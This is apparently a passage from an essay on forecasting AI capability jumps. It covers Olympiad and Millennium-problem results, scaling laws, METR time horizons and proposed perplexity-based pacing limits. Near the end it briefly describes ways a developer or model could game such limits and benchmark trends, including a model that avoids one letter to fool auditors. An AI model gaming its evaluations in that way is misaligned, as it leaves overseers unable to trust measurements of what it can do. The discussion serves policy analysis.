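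Process supervision, the most detailed public clue, may also have pointed to the wrong method. When the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model, R1, in January 2025, it reported that rewarding correct final answers worked well and that grading each step hadn't been worth the extra computation.

OpenAI's rivals had read the same papers and news reports and had a strong commercial reason to work out what was coming, but none of them had a comparable model on the market when o1 came out in September 2024. DeepSeek showed a preview of its own model only ten weeks later.

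No well-known survey or forecasting question from 2023 seems to have described such a model, so there is no forecast to score. This is a common problem with jumps, because people can forecast only what someone has thought to ask about. The Q* reports gave outsiders almost ten months' notice that models might learn to reason, and chain-of-thought prompting gave them more than two and a half years'. Outsiders had very little notice of when this would happen or how much difference it would make.

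### Forecasting an Olympiad gold medal

Forecasters have a longer record in mathematics. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems each year for the best school students from about 100 countries, and roughly one contestant in twelve wins a gold medal. In 2020 OpenAI researchers trained a language model to write formal proofs. A public library of formal mathematics accepted some of its short, new proofs, but Olympiad problems were far beyond it.

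People underestimated AI's progress in mathematics from the start. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of scores on MATH, a benchmark of competition-style problems. The forecasters expected the best model to score about 13% in June 2022, but Google's Minerva scored 50%. One of Steinhardt's students, Alexander Wei, predicted a score of 30% for July 2025 and thought other people were too optimistic. That month Wei, by then at OpenAI, announced that one of the company's models had achieved a gold-medal score on the International Mathematical Olympiad.

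In early 2022, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, each estimated the chance that an AI would reach gold by the end of 2025. Christiano, who expected AI to improve fairly smoothly, put it at less than 8%, while Yudkowsky, who expected more abrupt jumps, put it at more than 16%. The result favours Yudkowsky by only about two to one. Someone who had trusted the two equally should now give his view about two-thirds of the weight, which is far from settling whether progress is smooth.

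Later that year, a larger group of 169 superforecasters and experts in relevant fields made forecasts in a tournament covered by the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. The table shows the probabilities they gave to AI results that later happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
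| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a set of exam questions | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Better language models raised all four results, so the superforecasters in the tournament made one large mistake about the pace of progress rather than four separate ones. Their figures would put the chance of all four results occurring together at one in 32,000 only if the results were independent.

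Those forecasts came three years before the gold medals, and a much clearer sign came one year before. In July 2024 Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of gold. People had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35, enough for gold. They worked in ordinary language within the contest's time limits, but both failed on the hardest problem.

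Forecasters had also become better at predicting benchmark scores a year ahead. Epoch AI analysed predictions for 2025 that 421 people made around the start of that year. The best score on the main FrontierMath set, which is easier than Tier 4, had been 2% until OpenAI's o3 model raised it to 24%. The median forecast for the end of the year was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The forecasters overestimated progress on a programming benchmark (88% forecast, 80.9% actual) and badly underestimated it on a cybersecurity benchmark (62% forecast, 82% actual).

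Most of these forecasters expected very powerful AI fairly soon, so they weren't typical. But those who expected it after 2030 predicted the scores about as well as those who expected it earlier. People with quite different views of the future could therefore agree on next year's benchmark score but disagree about what a model with that score could do in research.

### Expectations in late 2025

The most useful forecasts concern the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute named seven in 2000 and offered a million dollars for each, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes a standing panel of 339 experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys about AI every month. From 18 August to 15 September 2025, the panel forecast when AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of these problems.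 OpenAI's system solved one on 5 September 2026, so the survey shows what experts thought about a year earlier.

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least 50%, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

Many of the optimists relied on a remark by Demis Hassabis, who had said in January 2025 that DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the Millennium problems and would need a year or a year and a half. They also pointed to the Olympiad golds and to the ease of checking a proof. The pessimists replied that Olympiad problems take an afternoon and can be solved with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Several said that language models could not make the necessary conceptual leap and that AI would need "entirely new architectures".

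That was the claim about fundamental obstacles applied to mathematics, and it held up poorly. OpenAI's account of its solution a year later describes a more capable model, thousands of cooperating agents and ordinary tools, but no new architecture.

Other well-informed people were doubtful too. The president of the Clay Institute said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the Millennium problems. Scott Aaronson, quoted that September in Willison (2025), described how GPT-5 had helped him past a difficulty in a quantum computing proof after several wrong attempts, but he thought AI "almost certainly can't write the whole research paper" yet. He was probably right about the models of the time. On the forecasting site Metaculus (2024), the median date for an AI to solve a Millennium problem on its own was December 2035, though only 17 people had answered and the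 question required publication in a peer-reviewed journal.

The panel's figures need correcting before anyone can score them. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that a problem counted as solved only when the Clay Institute said so, which its rules allow no sooner than two years after publication. A yes by the end of 2027 therefore required a solution published by the end of 2025, so the superforecaster Dan Mayland gave 2% for 2027. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, mostly because he took Hassabis's remark seriously.

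On those rules the low forecasts for 2027 will turn out to be correct, even though AI solved a problem in 2026. The forecast for 2030 is more informative. It required a solution by the end of 2028, about 3.3 years after the survey. If the chance was the same in each year, the median of 20% implies a yearly chance of

1 − 0.8^(1/3.3) ≈ 6.5%.

The figure the experts had in mind was probably somewhat higher. The institute took more than seven years to recognise the one earlier solution, and some experts may have allowed for a similar delay.

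### Fifteen months of mathematics

The first news after the survey came in October 2025, when an OpenAI executive mistakenly said that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős, a mathematician who left more than a thousand. The model had found existing solutions that the keeper of the list of Erdős problems didn't know about. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 and a proof-writing system called Aristotle solved an Erdős problem more or less by themselves. The problem was minor, and the mathematician Terence Tao cautioned that such problems vary enormously in difficulty.

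The first famous one was resolved on 20 May 2026. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows barely faster than *n*. *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how an internal OpenAI model used advanced number theory to construct sets with about *n*^(1+*ε*) such pairs, where *ε* is around 10⁻³⁸. This improvement is tiny, but any fixed *ε* above zero refutes the conjecture. A human mathematician, Will Sawin, soon raised the exponent to about 1.014.

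In July, Fortune (2026) reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude Fable 5 had settled the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem from 1939. In September, AI solved its first Millennium problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem was whether a smoothly moving fluid could reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives an unusually exact chronology of how the company's system showed that it could.

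OpenAI began training a new model on 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and they set groups of agents to work on all the open ones. About 100 agents first took roughly 50 hours to solve a related problem about fluids without viscosity. The company then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes. A group of about 10,000 found the solution on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents had started. Writing and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours, and OpenAI published on 8 September.

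The rumour was wrong. It came from work by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had solved a different problem about fluids without viscosity. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* calls the result massive but controversial. The model had existed for eight days when it solved the problem, and the public heard three days later. A year's warning for outsiders could only have come from the weaker models before it.

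In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams) refuted two assumptions on which many other results in the theory of computing depended. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The obvious methods take time proportional to *n*² for a list of *n* numbers, and researchers had assumed that no method could reduce the exponent. The new method takes about *n*^1.9992. For a list of a billion numbers, it would save less than 2% of the time even if it had no extra overhead, so the improvement's importance is theoretical. The APSP problem is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, and its exponent fell from 3 to 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened.

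A forecaster could hardly have predicted this by asking when AI would prove the things experts believed, because most experts believed the opposite.

The next day OpenAI released 706 results at once. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns puzzles in which each rule links two unknowns, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. The conjecture holds that, unless all the problems in a huge class known as NP are easy, no efficient method can reliably tell puzzles where nearly all the rules can be satisfied together from puzzles where almost none can. It implies, with the same exception, that the standard approximate methods for many practical problems are the best possible. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (October 2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof's construction is completely new. That is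 hard to reconcile with the view that these systems can only recombine what people already know.

The Riemann hypothesis came last. It concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. If these points lie where Riemann thought, the number of primes below *x* stays within roughly √*x* of a known estimate. In August Anthropic had asked an unreleased Claude model to prove the hypothesis. Anthropic reported that the model failed but produced a new result about the zeta function. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described the hypothesis as "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". About three months later, on 20 November, Alpöge announced the proof.

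Even then, forecasters still underestimated the pace of progress. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Prediction markets gave the Riemann hypothesis low odds, and Tao had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. One miss at 10% proves little, since events given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. But the superforecasters were looking only a few months ahead, and they already knew about Navier–Stokes.

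The problem may also have been easier than people thought. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without AI and shown it to colleagues months earlier. Mathematicians are still checking it. If the proof holds up, part of the surprise came from overestimating the problem's difficulty rather than underestimating AI.

### Comparing the cases

The table counts notice from the first partial result, and treats the Erdős problem of January 2026 as the partial result for research mathematics.

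| | Go | Reasoning models | Olympiad gold | Navier–Stokes | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First published idea | 1994 | January 2022 | 2020 | 2020 | 2020 |
| First partial result | December 2014 | May 2023 | July 2024 | January 2026 | January 2026 |
| Known inside the developer | October 2015 | By November 2023, according to press reports | July 2025 | 5 September 2026 | Not disclosed |
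| Public result | January 2016 | September 2024 | July 2025 | 8 September 2026 | 20 November 2026 |
| Notice from partial result | 13 months | 15 months | 12 months | 8 months | 10 months |
| Earlier forecasts | Five years at most, or about ten | None known | 2.3% and 8.6%, made in 2022 | For any Millennium problem, 10% by 2027 and 20% by 2030 | The same |

In mathematics, the length of notice depends heavily on which earlier event counts as the first partial result. Outsiders had almost 14 months' notice of Navier–Stokes if it was the Olympiad golds, but less than four if it was the unit distance problem. The same events could therefore be used to argue that a year's notice is normal or that it isn't.

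In every case, an informed outsider could have said a year ahead that the field was moving quickly. Predicting how far it would go was harder, and predicting when was harder still. In September 2025, many people expected AI to become more useful to mathematicians, but few expected it to solve the most famous problems within 15 months. Hassabis came closest on timing. He had suggested 12 to 18 months for Navier–Stokes, and OpenAI, not DeepMind, solved it about 20 months later. The public had no good way of knowing that his optimism deserved more weight than the Clay Institute's doubts.

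Each forecast implies a chance that the jump would come within the following year. A median wait of ten years, like Coulom's for Go, implies about 7% in the first year if the chance is the same every year. Bowling's limit of five years implies 20% if he thought each year equally likely. The panel's forecast for a Millennium problem implies about 6.5%. All are above 5%, so a government that prepared for any risk above 5% would have been ready for both jumps.

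The same government would have prepared for many things that didn't happen. If it watched 20 possible feats, each with a 7% chance of happening within a year, it should expect one or two of them in that time and not the other 18 or 19. The forecasters gave it a continuing reason to take a jump seriously, which would help it decide whether to keep a plan ready but not when to use it.

### Why three cases cannot give a general rate

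These cases are famous because something dramatic happened, and it is easy to forget the promising results that no jump followed. IBM's Watson beat the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and IBM promoted it as the start of a revolution in medicine. In 2022, IBM sold much of its health business. A proper estimate would require listing promising partial results before anyone knew what followed, then counting how many led to a jump within a year or two.

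Even without this problem, three cases are too few to generalize from. Go, reasoning models and the Olympiad each had a partial result about a year or more beforehand. But if only 37% of jumps gave that much notice, all three of a random sample would still do so about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). These three cases also weren't independent. Ilya Sutskever helped write the 2014 Go paper, the 2020 paper on formal proofs and the 2023 paper on process supervision. In all three fields a computer can check whether an answer is right, so they are weak evidence of how a jump would arrive in messier work.

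Systematic studies of forecasting are broader but seldom test jumps. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) compared a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers with one from 2016. The expected date for AI to write a bestselling novel had moved from 2059 to 2034, while the combined forecast for human-level AI had hardly changed, from 2058 to 2060. In the 2016 survey, which Grace led, researchers thought AI would need more than 40 years to routinely devise and prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals. The size of the shift in the novel forecast suggests that a distant date from such a survey offers little assurance that an ability won't arrive in the next few years.

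EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms. Overall, events that people had given a certain probability happened about that often, though forecasts were biased in some very important areas. Forecasts could be accurate on average and still be seriously wrong about AI. If 1,000 of those million questions concerned jumps in AI, and forecasters were wrong by 50 percentage points on each, the average would change by only 0.05 points.

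The 2022 tournament comes closest to a direct test, with 38 questions now resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated progress in green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide, so they didn't underestimate new technology in general. Individual forecasters also failed to beat an algorithm that extended the current trend, partly because many of the questions were about things that change slowly. Such an algorithm can score well for years without predicting a jump.

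## Can a jump be predicted by measuring today's models?

Deutsch objects to forecasts made by algorithms that extend a trend, because such algorithms contain no explanation of the trend. Still, AI developers can often predict how well a large language model will predict text before they train it. Warning of a capability jump a year ahead also requires predicting what a model that good at predicting text will be able to do, and people have been much worse at that.

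### Predicting loss from smaller models

During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gives probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 90% gives 0.11. Researchers average this loss over text that wasn't in the training data.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates this loss to a model's size, data and computing power. Plotted on logarithmic axes, the relationship is close to a straight line over many orders of magnitude, as the online textbook chapter *Scaling Laws* explains. The best-known version came from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind in 2022:

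*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*.

Here *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *α* = 0.34 and *β* = 0.28 for their data. Their own model had 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, so its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Ten times the weights and ten times the data would take about a hundred times the computing power and reduce the loss only to about 1.81.

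OpenAI gave the most famous demonstration in March 2023, with GPT-4. Its engineers trained smaller models by the same method, using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power for each, and fitted a curve to their losses. Soon after GPT-4's training began, they used the curve to accurately predict its final loss on internal code. They also used models trained with up to a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power to predict its success on a set of programming problems.

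The same report included a trend that reversed. In a test called hindsight neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was wise given the odds, even if it turned out badly. Earlier models had done worse at this as they got bigger, so extending the trend would have predicted a lower score for GPT-4, but it got nearly every question right.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so an important change in a model's abilities can have almost no effect on it. Suppose the answers to sums make up one token in 100,000. If a model learns arithmetic and its loss on those tokens falls from 3 to zero, its average loss falls by only 0.00003.

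To predict a multiple-choice score, a forecaster also has to know how the model divides probability among the wrong options. A model that gives the right option a probability of 30% will choose it if the three wrong options get 25%, 25% and 20%, but not if they get 40%, 20% and 10%.

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. On three-digit addition, for example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of computing power, until the one with 13 billion weights did clearly better.

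Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford replied in 2023 that most of these jumps came from the scoring rule. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is the per-token accuracy raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten tokens are right |
|---|---|
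| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A smooth gain in the first column looks like a jump in the second. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules. When they instead counted the digits GPT-3 got wrong in its sums, it improved smoothly with size. They also made abilities seem to emerge in image networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

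Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and thought it incomplete, since some jumps appeared on tasks without long answers. In 2024 a group at Tsinghua University found that scores on several benchmarks stayed at the level of guessing until a model's loss fell below a threshold, even with a smooth scoring rule. So scoring rules explain many of the jumps, but probably not all.

The argument also doesn't settle what happens outside the laboratory, where many tasks are all or nothing. If nine of the ten digits in an account number are right, a bank transfer still goes to the wrong account. An ability starts to affect people when models get whole answers right, however smooth the underlying progress.

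Schaeffer and colleagues' result helps a forecaster who knows which small steps make up a task and how they combine. If a task needs ten correct tokens, and the error per token starts at 20% and halves every year, the forecaster can predict that the score will rise from 11% to 35% next year, then to 60%, then to 78%. The steps are easy to list for adding numbers, but nobody has such a list for proving a famous conjecture or running a research programme. Forecasters therefore had no smoothly changing quantity to track in the years when AI could do neither.

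### How far ahead the newer methods see

Researchers have tried several ways to link loss to abilities. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) splits the prediction into two steps. The first predicts a model's loss on the answers to a particular benchmark from the model's size and training data, and the second predicts its score from that loss. The researchers fitted both steps on small models that took about 1% of the computing power of their targets, which had 7 billion and 13 billion weights. The paper reports errors of less than 2 points on four benchmarks and an average error of 4 points across all the benchmarks tested.

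That is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation, but the conditions were favorable. The benchmarks were multiple-choice tests that small models could already partly do. The researchers also used versions of the target models from before the last stage of pretraining, so no change of method could make the forecast less accurate.

Another approach uses models that others have already released. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues found in 2024 that a single number summarises most of the differences in benchmark scores among about 100 public models. Scores on harder tasks, including some supposedly emergent ones, rise along an S-shaped curve as that number rises.

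*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) turned this into forecasts with dates. It compared two methods: predicting benchmark scores directly from release date or computing power, and first predicting a general measure of ability, then using that to predict the scores. In February 2025, its preferred two-step method predicted that the best agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, by the start of 2026. The best score at the end of 2025 was about 81%. The error of about 6 points was slightly smaller than that of the median forecast, 88%, among 421 people who made predictions around the start of 2025. The paper's forecast was too high, although the researchers had worried that their method would be too cautious because it didn't account for models that spend longer reasoning.

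In 2026, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* provided a broader check, using results from thousands of models to estimate the best score a developer could reliably reach with a given amount of pretraining. The paper fitted curves to earlier generations of models and tested them on later ones. The curves held for most tasks. The exception was mathematical reasoning, where later models scored above the older curve. A warning was most needed in mathematics, because it brought the biggest surprises of 2026.

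Fine-tuning gives a more direct way to predict new abilities. Charlie Snell and colleagues showed in 2024 that giving small models extra training on a task makes the ability appear at a smaller size. By varying the amount of extra training, they could estimate how large a model would need to be to show the ability without any. In the best cases, this predicted whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times the computing power. Epoch AI estimated around then that the computing power of the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year, so a fourfold increase corresponds to a little under a year's notice. This is the closest that this research comes to supporting the claim that a jump would be visible a year ahead. But the prediction requires someone to have thought of the ability and written a test for it, and a better training method could bring the ability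 forward without more computing power.

### Combining many benchmarks

A single benchmark is useful for only a year or two, between the time when every model fails it and the time when every model passes. A composite capability index joins many benchmarks into one longer scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with a formula from educational testing,

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*c* − *d*))),

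where *c* is the model's ability, *d* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Epoch AI estimates all the values together from a large table of results, so it can compare models that never took the same tests. It fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 and GPT-5 150.

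An index like this can reveal a change of pace only after it has happened. Epoch AI found that the best models had gained about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 a year after that. METR later examined Anthropic's progress on such an index. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research.

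Changes in slope matter a lot to a one-year forecast. A gain of 20 points takes 16 months at 15 points a year, but only eight months at 30 points a year. A forecaster who extended the index in October 2025 could have predicted twice as much warning time as there was, even with a straight line that fit the data well.

The number also doesn't correspond to a fixed ability to do work. Hong found that the two models at the top of Epoch AI's index in November 2026 fell short of its employee standard.

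### Measuring tasks by how long people take

METR's own measure, the task horizon, is easier to interpret. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. For tasks without a good human time, it uses an estimate. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that gives the chance of success for each length of task. One can write the curve as

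*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and *k* sets how quickly success falls off. With *h* = 16 hours and *k* = 0.85, the agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 3.1 hours. Those are close to METR's figures for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works, and agents usually finish much faster than people do. The 50% in a 50% horizon is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on about a third, never succeeded on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

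| Model | When METR added it | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours | Up to about 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | May 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The intervals are wide because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge the models. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

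Estimates of the doubling time vary by more than a factor of two. Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. After METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, the doubling time for models released since 2023 was about 4.3 months. For models released since 2024, it was 109 days on the old tasks and 89 on the new ones. METR says the trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks. The recent figures also come from few models, so they could reflect either a lasting acceleration or a temporary burst of progress from reinforcement learning.

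A forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, tested this kind of extrapolation. On 14 January 2026, when Opus 4.5 held the record at about five hours, she predicted that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40. Over thirteen months, five hours would grow to 18 if the horizon doubled every seven months and to 48 if it doubled every four, so her median was closer to the slower trend. Less than two months later, after Opus 4.6 was measured at 12 hours, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her software forecasts already felt "much too conservative". She didn't take the 12-hour figure literally, but expected progress to pass her forecast long before December.

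### From a day's work to a month's

Suppose a model has a horizon of 8 hours, or one working day. A working month is about 167 hours, which is about 21 times as long, or about 4.4 doublings. Its successors will reach a one-month horizon in about 17.5 months if the horizon doubles every four months, or in about 31 months if it doubles every seven.

The starting point is nearly as uncertain as the rate. If the time horizon doubles every four months, Mythos Preview's successors would need about 13.5 months to get from 16 hours to 167, the length of a month-long task. But even if that doubling time were exactly right, they would need about 17 months if Mythos Preview's true horizon was at the bottom of METR's interval, and about six if it was at the top.

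METR has checked how much some of its own choices affect its estimates. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting errors in the recorded task lengths could cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, with a possible range of 0 to 60%. A 30% cut equals about half a doubling, or two months of growth at the faster rate. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40% but hardly changed most other models'.

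A more awkward problem for anyone extending the trend line is that equal multiples of human task time may not mean equal amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid progress people saw while models were crossing that range may have been due to the tasks. Beyond that range, difficulty rises almost in a straight line, so the finding doesn't imply that progress must now slow down.

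*How to game the METR plot* is more critical. It points out that only 14 tasks in an earlier set were in the range of lengths that determined the leading models' results, and that developers were training their models on similar work. It also argues that the steady exponential follows almost automatically from the shape of the curve METR fits, since solving one more long task is enough to keep a model on the line. This is a good reason to distrust the exact doubling time, but not to doubt that models are improving, because whichever curve METR fits, newer models solve tasks that their predecessors failed.

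### Clean tasks and long tasks

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and require no knowledge of a particular firm. A two-hour task is one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours, not what an experienced person could do in that time on a familiar project. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it. So a one-month horizon on these tasks would not mean that AI could replace an employee for a month.

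Progress in software could give useful early warning of progress in messier jobs, because those jobs lag behind. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, from different starting points, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If the horizon for some messy job is a hundredth of the horizon for clean software tasks, and both double at the same rate, the job is about 6.6 doublings behind. The delay would be about 27 months if horizons double every four months, and about 47 months if they double every seven. But nobody has measured that ratio for most jobs, and the rates may not stay equal.

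In January, METR (2026) pointed out that all the tasks in its suite are self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months involves other people. Nobody does three-year tasks alone, so it is unclear what a three-year horizon would mean, and more data can't settle that by itself. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the lengths of the rest were estimates.

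High reliability is hard to measure for similar reasons. To find the length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time, METR would need about 300 very different tasks in each band of lengths, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% were faulty, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be zero. Bouchard's standard of 99.999% is far beyond any such test. METR can't check how fast horizons at higher reliability are growing, but it expects the rate to be similar because its 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

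In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used them to assess public models on work that matters for AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgement. When asked to design new tests of AI, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks like these are closer to the work that would matter for a jump, but they give no trend to extrapolate when every model scores near zero.

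### Loss as a shared yardstick

Because benchmarks keep losing their usefulness, OpenAI has proposed measuring models by loss again. On 22 November 2026 its chief scientist published the company's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare models by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 6 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. He suggested that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross each limit until people can understand and monitor AI well enough. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that on 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, called for agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability,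 with safeguards before each step up.

The published curve is a good test of whether loss would have warned anyone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that it barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a period of almost three years that included the first reasoning models. It then fell sharply from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2, and fell further with a model OpenAI had not released. An outsider who had seen the curve in early 2026 would have had a sign of the change some months before the famous mathematical results of the autumn, but OpenAI published it only after those results. Toby Ord also suspects that the curve's shape may partly come from how OpenAI measured it, and the company admits that it used little text for the measurement.

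Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with his own company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, which comes later. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3, and 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, gives fuller figures. Capability here is a score on Anthropic's own composite index.

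| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model. The jump to reasoning models also didn't show up in loss, because it came from a change in the second stage of training. The same happened on a smaller scale with Anthropic's models, where capability rose from 130 to 140 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet with almost no change in loss.

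Even where loss does fall, nobody knows which abilities a given loss corresponds to. Yudkowsky responded to OpenAI's graph by saying that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on its scale. Pachocki acknowledges that loss is detached from evaluations people can act on. He also notes that the floor, the *E* in the scaling law, is unknown, so a forecaster can't say how much further loss can fall.

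Comparing companies is harder still, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models both give a certain word a probability of 25%. If one treats the word as a single token, its loss is 1.39. If the other splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 50%, its average loss per token is 0.69, although both models predict the word equally well. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a neutral third party could solve this with a shared set of texts, but they worry more about cheating. A very capable model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, because it would give that letter a probability of zero. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

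Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal as one part of a larger scheme. Kaplan worries that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. A limit would also change what forecasters could infer from loss. Companies could keep discovering better training methods without using them in a full-sized model, so loss would stay flat while the potential for a jump grew. Larsen and colleagues expect that a company could then catch up very quickly if the limit were relaxed or the company broke it.

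## Could the notice be much shorter than a year?

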